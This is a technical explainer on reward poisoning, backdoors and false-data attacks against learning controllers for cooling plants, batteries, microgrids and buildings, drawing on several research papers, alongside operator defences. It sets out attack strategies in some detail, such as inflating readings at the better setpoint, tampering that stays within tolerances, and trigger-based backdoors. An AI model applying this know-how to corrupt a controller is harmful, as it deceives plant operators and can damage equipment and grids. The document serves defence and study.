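Each heat flow in kilowatts is about 4.19 times the water flow in litres per second times the temperature change in degrees Celsius. Suppose 24 litres per second of chilled water cool from 12 to 7 °C, while 28.8 litres per second of condenser water warm by 5 °C. The heat flows are 503 and 603 kW, so the chiller should draw the difference, about 100 kW. If its meter reads 50 kW, as it might if a sensor has slipped, the mismatch is obvious. The same balance can expose a badly wrong water-temperature sensor, but it doesn't show which instrument is at fault. Checking an aisle temperature requires a second probe at the same height and position, because air temperature varies around a rack.

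An accurate meter can still mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. In *Heat Behind the Meter*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2021) examined small data centres where several tenants keep their own servers and share the cooling. The operator uses each tenant's metered power to estimate how much heat the cooling must remove, because nearly all server power becomes heat. But a server with a built-in battery can draw 200 W through the meter and 100 W from the battery, releasing 300 W of heat. In a simulated year at an 8 kW site, a tenant with 10% of the capacity could cause overheating emergencies more than 3% of the time.

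The attacker in that study wanted to slow or shut down other tenants' servers, not mislead a learning controller. The hidden heat would still distort a reward based on the ratio of cooling power to server power. If the plant needs 30 W of cooling power for every 100 W of heat, it uses 90 W to remove this server's 300 W. The calculated ratio is then 90/200 = 0.45 instead of 0.30, and the controller learns to avoid the settings it was using.

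The battery recharges through the meter, so metered energy and heat agree over a full cycle. In the simulation, the battery could power an attack for 12 minutes and needed an hour to recharge. Comparing metered energy with heat every few minutes could therefore reveal the extra heat, which would barely show in daily totals. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing readings from temperature sensors and power meters, and inspecting tenants' servers for batteries. To find the source, the operator has to measure airflow as well as the temperature of the air leaving each server, because a faster fan can carry away more heat without making that air hotter. The instruments are easy to buy, but many data centres had not installed them.

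### Why a small bias passes

Every comparison between instruments needs a tolerance, because even accurate instruments give slightly different readings. In the chiller example, an error of 0.1 °C in each temperature difference shifts the two heat flows by about 10 and 12 kW. If errors of this size are typical and independent, the balance is usually off by about √(10² + 12²) ≈ 16 kW. A much tighter tolerance would cause constant false alarms, so the check would miss the 8 kW meter error from the setpoint example.

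Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Manipulation*, showed how far an attacker might get within such tolerances. They simulated a 12 MWh battery that supports a small grid with its own solar farm. No sensor can easily measure a battery's charge directly, so software estimates it from voltage and current. The grid's control centre checked the data in three ways:

- Every reading had to lie within its permitted range.
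- The voltage and current had to fit the measurements from the rest of the grid. The software found the grid state that best matched all the readings, added up the squared mismatches and raised an alarm if the sum, called the *residual*, exceeded a threshold.
- The reported charge had to match the control centre's own estimate, which it made from the reported voltage and current.

The attacker could change only the battery's voltage, current and charge readings, and trained a program to add small errors that accumulated over hours. When the goal was to make the error as large as possible, the reported charge finished as much as 17.9 percentage points above the true charge. When the goal was an error of 30 points, the error reached as much as 26.2 points. Every residual stayed below the threshold. In one run, the battery was down to 3.2% of its capacity while the reading at the control centre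 was about 21%.

The third check added little protection because it depended on the same corrupted data. The attacker calculated the false charge from the false voltage and current with the control centre's own method, so the two estimates agreed. To do this, the attacker needed to know the estimator's parameters, and could also see measurements from the rest of the grid. The attack in the study misled a scheduling system and did not involve a reward. But a learning controller that is penalised for draining its battery too far could fail to receive that penalty if it relied on the same false charge.

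The attack raised the median residual from 0.062 to between 0.072 and 0.081, an increase of 16–31%. An alarm based on the median over many hours might have caught the attack, which the check on individual readings missed, but the researchers did not test one. They also note that an attacker who could alter enough other measurements could keep the residuals at their normal level.

The operator of a cooling plant can use long-run averages in the same way, by averaging the mismatch separately for each setpoint and looking for a trend. A fixed sensor error produces roughly the same mismatch at every setpoint if the water flow is similar, whereas the meter bias in the setpoint example grows by 4 kW per degree. If the random error is 16 kW per reading, averaging 100 independent readings reduces it to 1.6 kW. Consecutive readings are rarely independent, so in practice this takes more data. The method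 fails if the attacker also controls the water sensors, since they can then make the heat balance match the false meter readings.

### Prices, reward code and stored records

Prices allow a stricter check than physical measurements because the contract or the market fixes their exact value. The operator can compare the tariff feed with a second source every hour. The monthly bill is a weaker check. If the plant uses 100 kWh in each of two hours, priced at €0.10 and €0.30 per kWh, and the feed swaps the two prices, the calculated total is still €40 and matches the bill. But the learner receives the low price for the expensive hour and the high price for the cheap one. An hourly comparison would catch the swap, unless both price sources get their data from the same compromised platform.

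For the gateway and data store, CISA recommends limiting who can read or write individual data points, and authorising, restricting and monitoring access by outside firms. It also lists *data diodes*, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode can stop an intruder in the data store from reaching the meters, but it will still pass false readings outwards. A controller in the cloud also needs a separate return path to send setpoints to the plant, and that path needs its own protection.

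Software can also check the form of incoming data. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity for Operational Technology Networks*, a market analysis of official guidance, describes checks that compare messages with a known good pattern when they enter a more trusted network. Checking form can stop malformed messages, but it can't distinguish a false reading of 96 kW from a true reading of 104 kW.

A short program maintained by a different team can check the reward calculation without a tolerance by recalculating each reward from the stored readings and the approved settings. If someone had halved the comfort weight in the first example of a building reward, the controller would have recorded −1.75 instead of −2.00, and the program would have flagged the difference. The program cannot detect false readings, because it uses the same readings as the controller.

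The plant's normal process for engineering changes should govern access to the reward code and settings. CISA's version of this process includes engineering, safety and operational reviews, formal authorisation, and a full backup before and after each change. These reviews make it harder to edit the reward secretly, but reviewers can still approve a badly designed one. Automatic software updates also need to go through the process, because otherwise they could change the reward without review.

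The main protection for stored training data is a signed log. The system signs each record as it is written and includes a fingerprint of the previous record, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain. The operator should keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else, or an intruder could delete the newest records without breaking the chain. Anyone who obtains the signing key can rebuild the whole chain, so the key should not be on the same server as the data.

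A signed log also does not show which records the learner used. A cleaning script that discards unusually expensive periods can bias the training data without changing any rewards. A controller that operates at five-minute intervals produces 288 records a day, so the operator can compare that number with the size of the training set and ask for a reason for every exclusion. Signing preserves false readings as well as true ones, and it does not protect the months of records that a plant may have used to train its controller before signing began.

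## Estimating how much tampering a controller can withstand

Every check on the reward channel has a tolerance, so an operator needs to know whether a bias small enough to pass could still change the policy. The heat balance in the chiller example was usually off by about 16 kW. In the setpoint example, the best setting and the one the learner ended up with differed by only 4 kW.

A false reward has to outweigh that difference in value before the learner changes its choice. How hard this is depends on how far an attacker can shift each reward and the rewards in total, whether the controller learns during operation or from a log, and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually study a *white-box* attacker, who knows how the plant responds and how the controller learns. A *black-box* attacker has to estimate both by watching the system.

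### Making the good setting look expensive

Suppose a cooling controller chooses between two setpoints that draw 100 kW and 104 kW, and an attacker wants it to choose the second. The attacker can report the 100 kW setting as 105 kW whenever the controller tries it, and leave the readings at the 104 kW setting unchanged. The controller then learns to prefer the 104 kW setting because it appears to draw less power. The attacker could instead under-report the power at the 104 kW setting, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the controller used it.

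Once the controller has settled, it rarely tries the better setting, so the attacker has almost nothing left to falsify. An engineer who checks the power meter against a second instrument will find that they agree, because the plant is drawing the 104 kW shown on the display. The displayed power is 4% higher than before the attack, whereas in the setpoint example it fell to 96 kW, but the engineer could easily blame the rise on hot weather or a heavier load.

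With more than two settings, the attacker has to make every setting that truly costs less than the target appear to cost more. In the table for the setpoint example, this means adding just over 4 kW at the true optimum and just over 3 kW at one degree on either side. The settings above +2 degrees already cost more than the target and need no change.

How quickly the need for tampering falls depends on how the controller explores. If it chooses at random between the two settings for 10% of its decisions, it tries the better one in 5% of all decisions. At five-minute intervals, an attacker would have to falsify about 14 readings a day, indefinitely. Many algorithms explore less as they gain experience. If the number of tries grew with the square root of the number of decisions, there would be 100 tries in the first 10,000 decisions (1%) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1%). AGFT, the processor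 controller, can discard a frequency after three poor samples, and the attacker would not need to falsify any more readings for that frequency afterwards.

In a log of past operation, making a bad setting look better may take less tampering than making a good one look worse. Suppose the log has 9,000 records of the good setting at 100 kW and 1,000 of the bad setting at 104 kW. To make the good setting look worse than the bad one, the attacker must add just over 4 kW to the average of 9,000 records, a total change of about 36,000 kW. To make the bad setting look better, the attacker must subtract the same amount from only 1,000 records, a total of about 4,000 kW. The settings that operators seldom used are therefore the most exposed.

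### How large each false reward must be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives limits for a learner that stores its estimates Q(s, a) in a table. The white-box attacker can change any number of rewards, each by at most Δ in either direction.

Like any constant offset, adding Δ to every reward shifts the estimates by Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no pattern of changes can move an estimate further than this from its true value. Now take two actions whose true values differ by G. At worst, the attacker lowers the better one by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises the other by the same amount. The order cannot change if

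Δ < (1 − γ)G/2

If G is the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, a learner eventually finds the best policy as long as the tampering stays within this limit. If G is instead the largest gap that a particular target policy has to overcome, tampering within the limit cannot make the learner adopt that policy, although the learner may still not find the best one. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

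They also constructed an attack that always succeeds when

Δ > (1 + γ)G/2

where G is again the largest gap. The attack starts from a table of values in which the target actions win, and works backwards through the update rule to rewards that would produce that table.

The test case was a corridor with five positions, in which each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it stood at the far end. With γ = 0.9, the attack was impossible when the limit on changes to each reward was below 0.0069, and possible when it was above 0.132. The theory does not establish whether the attack is possible between those two values.

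The upper end of this uncertain range is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower end, so the range widens as the controller plans further ahead. The factor is 19 in the corridor and 199 for a controller with γ = 0.99, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' data centre. If the choice between the 100 and 104 kW settings has no later effects, G is 4 kW. With γ = 0.99, safety is then guaranteed only if errors stay below 0.02 kW, which no realistic check on a cooling plant could enforce, and an attack is guaranteed to succeed only above 3.98 kW. The attacker actually needs just over 2 kW, which can be added to the figure for one setting and subtracted from the figure for the other. For a controller that considers only the immediate reward, γ is zero and both thresholds equal 2 kW, so the calculation gives a usable answer.

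The corridor experiments also showed that the upper threshold is too cautious. Attacks succeeded with a limit of 0.1, well below 0.132.

Zhang and colleagues compared attackers who apply a fixed change to the reward for each state and action with *adaptive* attackers, who also watch the learner's table and adjust each false reward to it. They counted the steps, out of 100,000, at which the learner did not yet have the target policy. The count was 9,430 for a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 and about 30 for an adaptive attack with a limit of 1, though the different limits make the comparison uneven. In a fairer test, every attacker had a limit of 2 and the corridor had between 3 and 12 positions. The time needed grew exponentially with the corridor's length for the best fixed attack, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks.

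When the limit was only 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Reading the learner's estimates is therefore most useful to an attacker who can also make large changes. An operator can remove much of that advantage by rejecting implausibly large rewards, even if the attacker can still read the estimates.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. The gap has to grow relative to how much the attacker can change the reward. For example, a penalty for compressor starts, counted by a device the attacker cannot reach, would lower the score of a bad setting that also causes wear. Multiplying the whole reward by ten would not help against a false meter, because it would enlarge the effect of the false reading just as much.

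### When the total can stay small

Limiting the change to each reward does not limit the total change. An attacker can keep the total small by reducing the rewards for good settings, but this does not work for every controller and target. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether it works in a broad class of decision problems.

Each problem has T episodes with a fixed number of decisions in each. A list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a sum of the features weighted by θ, and the probabilities of the next states also depend linearly on the features. A table with a separate entry for every such combination is a special case.

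Under their definition, an attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of the episodes and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. A problem is attackable for a given target if such an attack exists against every *no-regret* learner. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start, and a no-regret learner's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

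The test looks for false weights that make a number ε as large as possible under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action must be worth at least ε more than any other action under the false rewards.
- The false reward must equal the true one whenever the controller follows the target policy.
- The false weights must stay within a size limit, √d, which keeps the false rewards bounded.

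The largest possible ε is the *margin*, ε*. The problem is attackable for that target if ε* is positive, and it resists attacks that use little tampering if ε* is zero or negative. The calculation is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably, but it requires knowing the true rewards and how the plant responds to each action.

The second condition describes the attacker who leaves rewards true at the bad setting. Such an attacker changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target. Each departure appears to cost the learner at least ε*, so

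number of departures ≤ regret/ε*

Suppose a learner has a regret of 100 after 10,000 episodes of one decision each. With a margin of 0.5, it departs from the target at most 200 times, and with a margin of 0.05, at most 2,000 times. With a margin of 0.01, the formula allows 10,000 departures, one for every decision. With a small positive margin, the effect of the tampering therefore fades eventually, but perhaps not within the life of the plant.

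### Why some targets resist

Shared features can prevent an attacker from lowering one action's estimated reward without also changing another's. For example, a controller might choose a low or high fan speed by day and by night. At both times the true reward is 0.8 for low speed and 0.5 for high speed, and the attacker can report any reward between 0 and 1. The controller's model ignores the time of day and has only two weights, one for each speed.

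The attacker wants high speed at night and low speed by day. This target uses both speeds, so if the attacker leaves its rewards true, both weights are fixed at their true values. Low speed then still looks better at night by 0.3, so the margin is −0.3. The attacker could lower the reward for low speed at night, but the model would apply the change to the daytime as well. Correcting the daytime effect would require false rewards every day, so the tampering would not fade.

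| What the model distinguishes | Target policy | Margin | Can the tampering fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | High at night, low by day | −0.3 | No |
| Fan speed | High at all times | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fan speed and time of day | High at night, low by day | 0.5 | Yes |

In the second row, the target never uses low speed, so the attacker can report it as worthless. The same controller is robust against one bad policy and vulnerable to another, so an operator has to run the test for every policy that would do serious harm. In the third row, a more detailed model removes the protection. But a coarse model also prevents the controller from learning real differences between day and night, so it is not a good defence in general.

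A limit on each reward can also protect a controller. In the earlier pre-cooling example, a day cost €8 with pre-cooling and €10 without it. To make pre-cooling look worse without falsifying any other day, the attacker has to add more than €2 to the reported cost of the day with pre-cooling. If they can alter the morning and afternoon readings by no more than €1 each, they can only make the two costs look equal.

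The attacker could still succeed by reporting the €10 afternoon as €9 and adding €1 to each reading on days with pre-cooling. But the controller would then skip pre-cooling almost every day, so the attacker would have to falsify almost every afternoon. Someone who can tamper indefinitely may therefore still reach a target that resists limited tampering.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. For a table-based learner with a limit of Δ on the change to each reward, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the margin as 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the upper threshold from 2020. In the corridor with a limit of 0.1, the margin is about −0.03, yet the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded there. Zhang and colleagues measured how soon the learner adopted the target and did not limit the total change.

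The proof for negative margins is also limited because it shows only that at least one no-regret learner resists attacks that use little tampering. The example is LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that favours actions it has seldom tried and has no special protection against false rewards. The version in the proof pulls its weights towards zero more strongly over time, while the original uses a small, constant pull. An operator using a different algorithm cannot assume the same resistance. Learners designed specifically to be robust are a separate defence.

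Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who does not know the true weights or the plant's behaviour. The attack first uses rewards that favour the target to steer the learner towards it, then uses the resulting records to estimate how large the later penalties must be. Under several assumptions, the total change grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 units over 10,000 episodes and about 32,000 over a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. Keeping details of the plant secret would slow such an attacker but not necessarily stop them. If this procedure fails to find an attack, the controller may still be unsafe, since a different design might work.

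### How well the test predicted real attacks

Few practical controllers have exactly linear rewards and dynamics, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear, then applied the test to that approximation. They used three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run, and balancing a pendulum. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees.

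Training the features involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task gave different features and sometimes different margins. The researchers collected 100 of these learned environments with each label, apparently for each task, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged success both by whether the attacker's total change levelled off and by whether the learner's policy approached the target.

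| Task | Vulnerable label: change levelled off | Vulnerable label: policy reached target | Robust label: change did not level off | Robust label: policy missed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the environments with a positive margin and in 5 to 12% of those classified as robust, depending on the task and the measure. The more common error was therefore to classify a vulnerable environment as robust, which is the error that matters to a defender. The measure of policy is also imperfect, because it compares the weights of two neural networks, and networks with different weights can behave alike.

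The same physical task could get a different label from one run to the next, depending on the features that the learner used, so an operator who retrains those features would have to repeat the test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also warn that a result for the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold for the original task. None of the three tasks involved energy, and a controller with 80 inputs and 22 outputs, like Zhan and colleagues', would probably be harder to approximate than a pendulum.

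For now, the test is better at finding weaknesses than at certifying safety. A clearly positive margin for a harmful policy is a good reason to protect the reward channel more strongly, but a negative margin is weak evidence that the controller can do without that protection.

### Poisoned logs and the 2.296% figure

In an earlier paper, *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who edits the rewards in a stored training log before a learner uses it. Zhang and colleagues consider this easier than an attack during operation, because the attacker can see all the data at once and doesn't have to react to the learner step by step. Ma and colleagues attacked problems with a finite list of states and also a *linear-quadratic* controller, a standard type in engineering. It assumes that the plant responds linearly and that costs rise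 with the square of deviations and control effort, much like the parabola in the setpoint example.

Huang and Zhu (2022) developed this case further in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*. Their simulated vehicle moves in three dimensions and should come to rest at the origin. A learner estimates the vehicle's dynamics and the cost formula from 400 records, then calculates the best policy. The attacker changed only the costs in those records. Huang and Zhu reported that falsifying 2.296% of the cost data was enough to make the learner steer the vehicle to another point, which they called dangerous.

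The percentage measures the size of the changes relative to the true costs, not the number of altered records. The researchers squared the 400 changes, added them up and took the square root, which gave 2.2107. The same calculation for the true costs gave 96.2731, so the ratio is 2.296%. A typical change was about 0.11 per record, against a typical cost of about 4.8. The attacker could spread small changes over the whole log, so spot checks for large errors in a few records would find little.

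The figure also depends on what the costs include. The records came from a vehicle under random commands, which produce higher costs than normal operation and so make the changes look relatively small. In an energy system, a large fixed load would similarly raise every metered cost, reducing the percentage without making the attack any harder. An operator should compare the size of a possible false reading with the cost difference between settings rather than with the total bill.

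The attack needed so little falsification partly because its goal was only to move the vehicle's resting point, the equivalent of shifting a setpoint. The poisoned policy still reacted to deviations exactly as the policy from the clean log did. Ignoring random disturbances, staying at the new point costs 2 units per step under the true cost formula, while staying at the origin costs nothing. The false costs also fitted a valid quadratic formula, so checking whether the records were consistent with such a formula would not have exposed them.

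Huang and Zhu tested a second learner that updates its policy during operation. After 22 updates it had nearly reached the same false resting point. This attacker falsified the rewards there too. With the false cost formula printed in the paper, each step at the new point would appear to cost about 0.58 units instead of 2, so the falsification would have to continue after the learner had settled.

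The paper also contains a reassuring result. The policy consists of a matrix K, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to each deviation, and an offset k. In the cost formula, D holds the weights on deviations, E the weights on control effort, and d a linear tilt. With stars for true values and daggers for false ones, small falsifications satisfy

‖K† − K*‖ ≤ C₁‖D† − D*‖ + C₂‖E† − E*‖

The vertical bars denote the size of a matrix. A similar bound holds for the offset k, with an extra term for changes to d. The maximum change in the policy is therefore proportional to the falsification, so a small falsification cannot make the policy jump. In the setpoint example, doubling the slope of the meter error likewise doubled the shift. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the plant, and they grow when the controlled plant is slow to settle or when the cost function puts little weight on control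 effort.

The inequality can also be read in reverse, to give the least falsification that could produce a particular change in policy, although Huang and Zhu describe it as an upper bound on what the attacker needs. A small change can still be harmful, as the vehicle's new resting point showed. The bound also depends on smooth costs and continuous settings, so it does not cover a plant that must choose between running one chiller and running two.

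Falsification of this kind cannot induce every policy. An unstable controller, for instance, is never optimal under a valid quadratic cost, and some stable controllers are also impossible to induce. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature carries over unchanged to the next step unless the controller corrects it. For any positive weights on deviation and effort, the best policy corrects less than 100% of the deviation at each step. A controller that corrects 150% is stable, because a deviation of 1 °C becomes −0.5 °C and then 0.25 °C, but no false weights could make a learner choose it. Huang and Zhu give general conditions for checking whether a policy can be induced. The protection applies only to learners that require the cost to have this form.

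### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

An attacker may want a controller that works well until a particular pattern, such as an unusual combination of readings, appears in its inputs. Such hidden behaviour is usually called a *backdoor*. During training, the attacker makes a harmful action look rewarding only when the pattern is present. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case where someone could tamper with rewards to plant a backdoor.

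The total amount of tampering can be small because the pattern is rare. In a log of 320,000 records, about as many as Zhan and colleagues used, a pattern found in 0.1% of them would appear 320 times. Each false reward still has to outweigh the true difference between the actions, so a limit on individual rewards remains useful even when a limit on total tampering would hardly matter. An attacker who can change only rewards has to choose a pattern that already occurs in training, while one who controls the simulator can insert a pattern.

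A backdoor remains after engineers freeze the policy, and acceptance tests that never include its trigger pattern will show normal energy savings. The margin test could in principle reveal the exposure, because it weights rarely visited and common states equally. But the operator would have to include the right pattern among the states and the harmful action in the target policy, and there may be too many combinations to try.

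## What attack experiments on energy and network controllers have found

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), a paper from the US national laboratory NLR, reports an experiment that tested both backdoors and reward poisoning on the same energy controller. A *microgrid* is a small power network with its own generators that can run without the main grid. When the microgrid runs alone, a controller has to keep its voltage and frequency steady as loads change. In the simulation, this controller was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a).

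The researchers attacked the controller with false sensor data, spoofed signals, backdoors, reward poisoning, and combined attacks that altered its readings and commands at the same time. Large sensor errors prevented the controller from determining the network's state, but were easier for operators to detect. Subtle changes, including those to the reward, also made control significantly worse, and conventional monitoring missed them. The combined attacks briefly destabilised voltage and frequency.

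The paper's abstract makes this comparison without giving numbers. It also describes the controller as already trained. A false reward can't retrain a policy that has stopped learning, so the reward-poisoning result presumably comes from a controller that was still learning. The researchers measured the loss of reward, which can mislead because an attacker who lowers the reported reward increases the measured loss even if the network runs exactly as before. They also measured deviations in voltage and frequency, which are better evidence of real harm.

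Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, simulated a group of cooperating controllers on a 14-node microgrid with six power sources. They named the shared reward feedback as a weak point but attacked only the measurements and the voltage commands. Either attack destabilised a system that had worked well in normal conditions. Neither microgrid study had minimising energy cost as its objective.

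### Poisoned participants in energy pricing

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies a microgrid in which a learner sets electricity prices to make a profit. Its customers are *prosumers*, who both use and generate electricity. The learner trains on trajectories, which are records of states, actions and rewards, from many microgrid controllers. The attacker alters the trajectories from a small share of those controllers.

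The learner improves its policy by following a *gradient*, the direction of change that the trajectories suggest will raise the reward. Roughly, each trajectory contributes

(result compared with the average) × (the change that would make its actions more likely)

and the learner moves by the average of these contributions. The attack alters each poisoned trajectory so as to reverse the direction of the estimated gradient. A false reward could do this alone, since a good result reported as worse than average changes the sign of the first factor. The attack in the paper alters trajectories, however, and does not have to confine itself to rewards.

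An invented example shows how corrupting a small share of trajectories can be enough to reverse the direction of learning. Suppose 100 controllers contribute one trajectory each, and each honest trajectory pushes the evening price up by one unit. If an attacker makes ten of the trajectories push it down by one unit instead, the average is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, and learning slows by a fifth. If each of the ten pushes it down by ten units, the average is (90 − 100)/100 = −0.1, and the learner starts to lower the price.

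Poisoning a small fraction of the controllers slowed learning significantly, and larger changes made the pricing agent run at a loss. Prosumers paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand. They may have used their batteries less because the badly learned prices gave them little reason to store cheap electricity.

Gunn and colleagues' defence removes the trajectories with the most influence on the gradient from the training data. In the example, it would remove the ten oversized trajectories and restore the average to 1. It would leave in ten false trajectories of ordinary size, so it would not stop the slower attack. It could also remove genuine records of unusual days, such as a heatwave, that a pricing agent could learn much from. The abstract presents the defence as a remedy but gives no figure for how much damage it prevents.

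Federated learning, where participants train a shared model but keep their own data, is also vulnerable to reward poisoning. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* describes a general method for poisoning policies trained this way. A firm that trains one controller on data from many buildings would have to limit how much any single building can contribute, or depend on the security of the least secure one.

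### A poisoned log for a ventilation controller

Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) poisoned the data log that a ventilation controller relied on (*Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*). They simulated an apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential testbed in Stockholm, using a digital replica in the building simulator IDA ICE. The controller reads the temperature every nine minutes and adjusts the airflow to hold the apartment at 21 °C.

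This controller is tuned from a log of recorded data rather than by reinforcement learning, so it has no reward and does not learn by trial. Engineers first record how the temperature responds to random airflow commands and specify how the room should respond, in this case by warming from 15 to 21 °C in about an hour. The method then works out which target temperatures would have produced the recorded temperatures if the room had already behaved as specified. Finally, it chooses values for a standard controller's three settings so that, given those targets, the controller's commands match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The controller therefore depends on its log as heavily as an offline reinforcement learner does.

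Russo and colleagues made 50 controllers from each of four kinds of log. They tested every controller for two simulated weeks with one person living in the apartment. Before any poisoning, the results were:

| Airflow commands in the log | Number of readings | Typical temperature error | Controllers that met the quality criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 0.13 °C | 100% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 0.12 °C | 100% |
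| Wide-ranging | 100 | 0.70 °C | 84% |
| Wide-ranging | 1,000 | 0.08 °C | 100% |

The attacker knew the specified response and could alter both the recorded commands and the recorded temperatures, within a limit on the total change. The attacker searched for the false log that would produce the controller with the worst fit to the true log. Small changes made temperature control much worse. Logs with wide-ranging commands were more vulnerable, although 1,000 readings of that kind had produced the most accurate controllers. With moderate commands, the attack did significant damage when the logs were long and less when they were short.

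More data helps against random sensor noise because random errors tend to cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that don't, so a longer log alone is no protection. The comparison between moderate and wide-ranging commands is less certain because the attacker's limit was a fixed percentage of the overall size of the recorded commands, which allowed larger changes in the wide-ranging logs.

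The study measured temperature, not energy. Russo and colleagues mention lower energy efficiency as something an attacker might want, but didn't test for it. They point out that a controller can fit the log badly and still control the room almost as well as before, so an attacker who targeted the controller's performance directly might do more damage.

### Forged readings at a home battery

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, falsified the inputs to a trained controller and did not alter its training data. They used CityLearn, a simulator that replays recorded demand and solar data from Californian homes. The controller charges and discharges one home's battery to reduce the electricity drawn from the grid. It has 31 inputs, including weather, prices, the battery's charge and the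 home's net consumption. In the main tests, the attacker could read the controller's neural network and alter all its inputs.

An attack that aimed only to change the controller's action succeeded at nearly every step but raised consumption just a little, because the controller often charged only slightly more or less than it should have. Small shifts also add little to the energy cost in the setpoint example.

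The researchers then trained a second agent to find the most wasteful action at each step, and forged readings that led the controller to take it. Power consumption more than tripled, but the readings were obviously distorted. As a compromise, their new method pushes the controller from charging to discharging, or the reverse, without targeting a particular amount. This had more than twice the effect of the simple attack, with about the same distortion.

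With carefully limited changes, the forged readings were statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones and still did significant harm. However, the differences between successive readings had a distinct distribution, which revealed the attack. An operator can check these differences on a battery or a cooling plant, but the check works better for forged observations than for poisoned rewards. For example, a meter that is wrong by a steady amount at each setpoint produces no unusual jumps while the setpoint stays the same.

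An attacker who could not read the neural network could still train an imitation of it on the controller's past readings and actions, and use the imitation to plan the forgeries. This also raised power use significantly, but required larger distortions for a similar effect.

Giving the same learning algorithm a fixed list of charging levels instead of a continuous range reduced the effect of the attack by about three-quarters. Training the controller against an adversary that learned alongside it also worked well against the attacker with the imitation. Neither result applies to reward poisoning, because a false reward can make the controller prefer the wrong level on a fixed list, and training against forged observations still relies on a reward that has not been tampered with.

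Elshazly, Elgarhy and colleagues (2024), in *False Data Injection Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Based Charging Coordination in Smart Grids*, studied a related system that shares out charging among home batteries. They designed five stealthy false-data attacks and a countermeasure, and considered the fairness of the charging as well as its security.

### When a false reward does the most damage

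A forged observation affects one decision at a time, whereas the effect of a false reward depends on what the controller has already learned. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) tested this in *When Critics Disagree* by varying the timing of false rewards. They simulated a radio link in which a panel of small reflecting elements steers the signal around an obstacle. The controller sets the elements and the transmission power. Its reward is the data rate, so it does not minimise energy cost.

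The controller uses an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which keeps two separate estimates of Q(s, a), known as critics. When the critics differ widely, the learner is unsure what an action is worth. The attack exploits those moments in three steps:

1. At each step, it measures the gap between the two critics.
2. It compares the gap with the previous 200 and selects the step if the gap is in the top quarter.
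3. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at a selected step with probability p.

With p = 0.5, the attack guided by the critics falsifies about one reward in eight. Tashman and Cherkaoui found that it did more damage than an attack that falsifies every second reward on a fixed schedule. The strength of the scheduled attack varied at random, so the two attacks may also have differed in the total amount of tampering.

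Subtracting from the reward at every second step affects good and bad actions alike, so on average it acts like a constant offset. Here, that adds noise but leaves the best policy unchanged. The gap between the critics depends on the state and the action, so an attack guided by it can change which action looks better.

The researchers also compared their guided attack with one that falsifies rewards while the learner is exploring. That attack did less harm because exploration fades as training goes on. The guided attack targets steps where the gap between the critics is in its top quarter. Such steps occur at every stage of training, so the total subtracted from the rewards keeps growing. With 1.5 subtracted from one reward in eight, the total reaches about 1,900 units after 10,000 steps. Because of this steady growth, the attack would not count as successful under the definition that Aguilar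 Escamilla and colleagues use.

Without an attack, a panel with 16 elements gave a much higher data rate than one with six, but the attack removed part of that advantage. In an energy system, an attack might similarly keep a new chiller from delivering its expected savings, and the operator might blame the chiller.

The results are curves averaged over ten runs, labelled "reward" in some places and "rate" in others. If the curves show the rewards the learner received, the subtraction alone would lower them by 1.5/8, or about 0.19, even if the controller's behaviour didn't change. The attacker also needs to read both critics, which usually means having access to the training computer. Someone with that access might be able to replace the policy outright.

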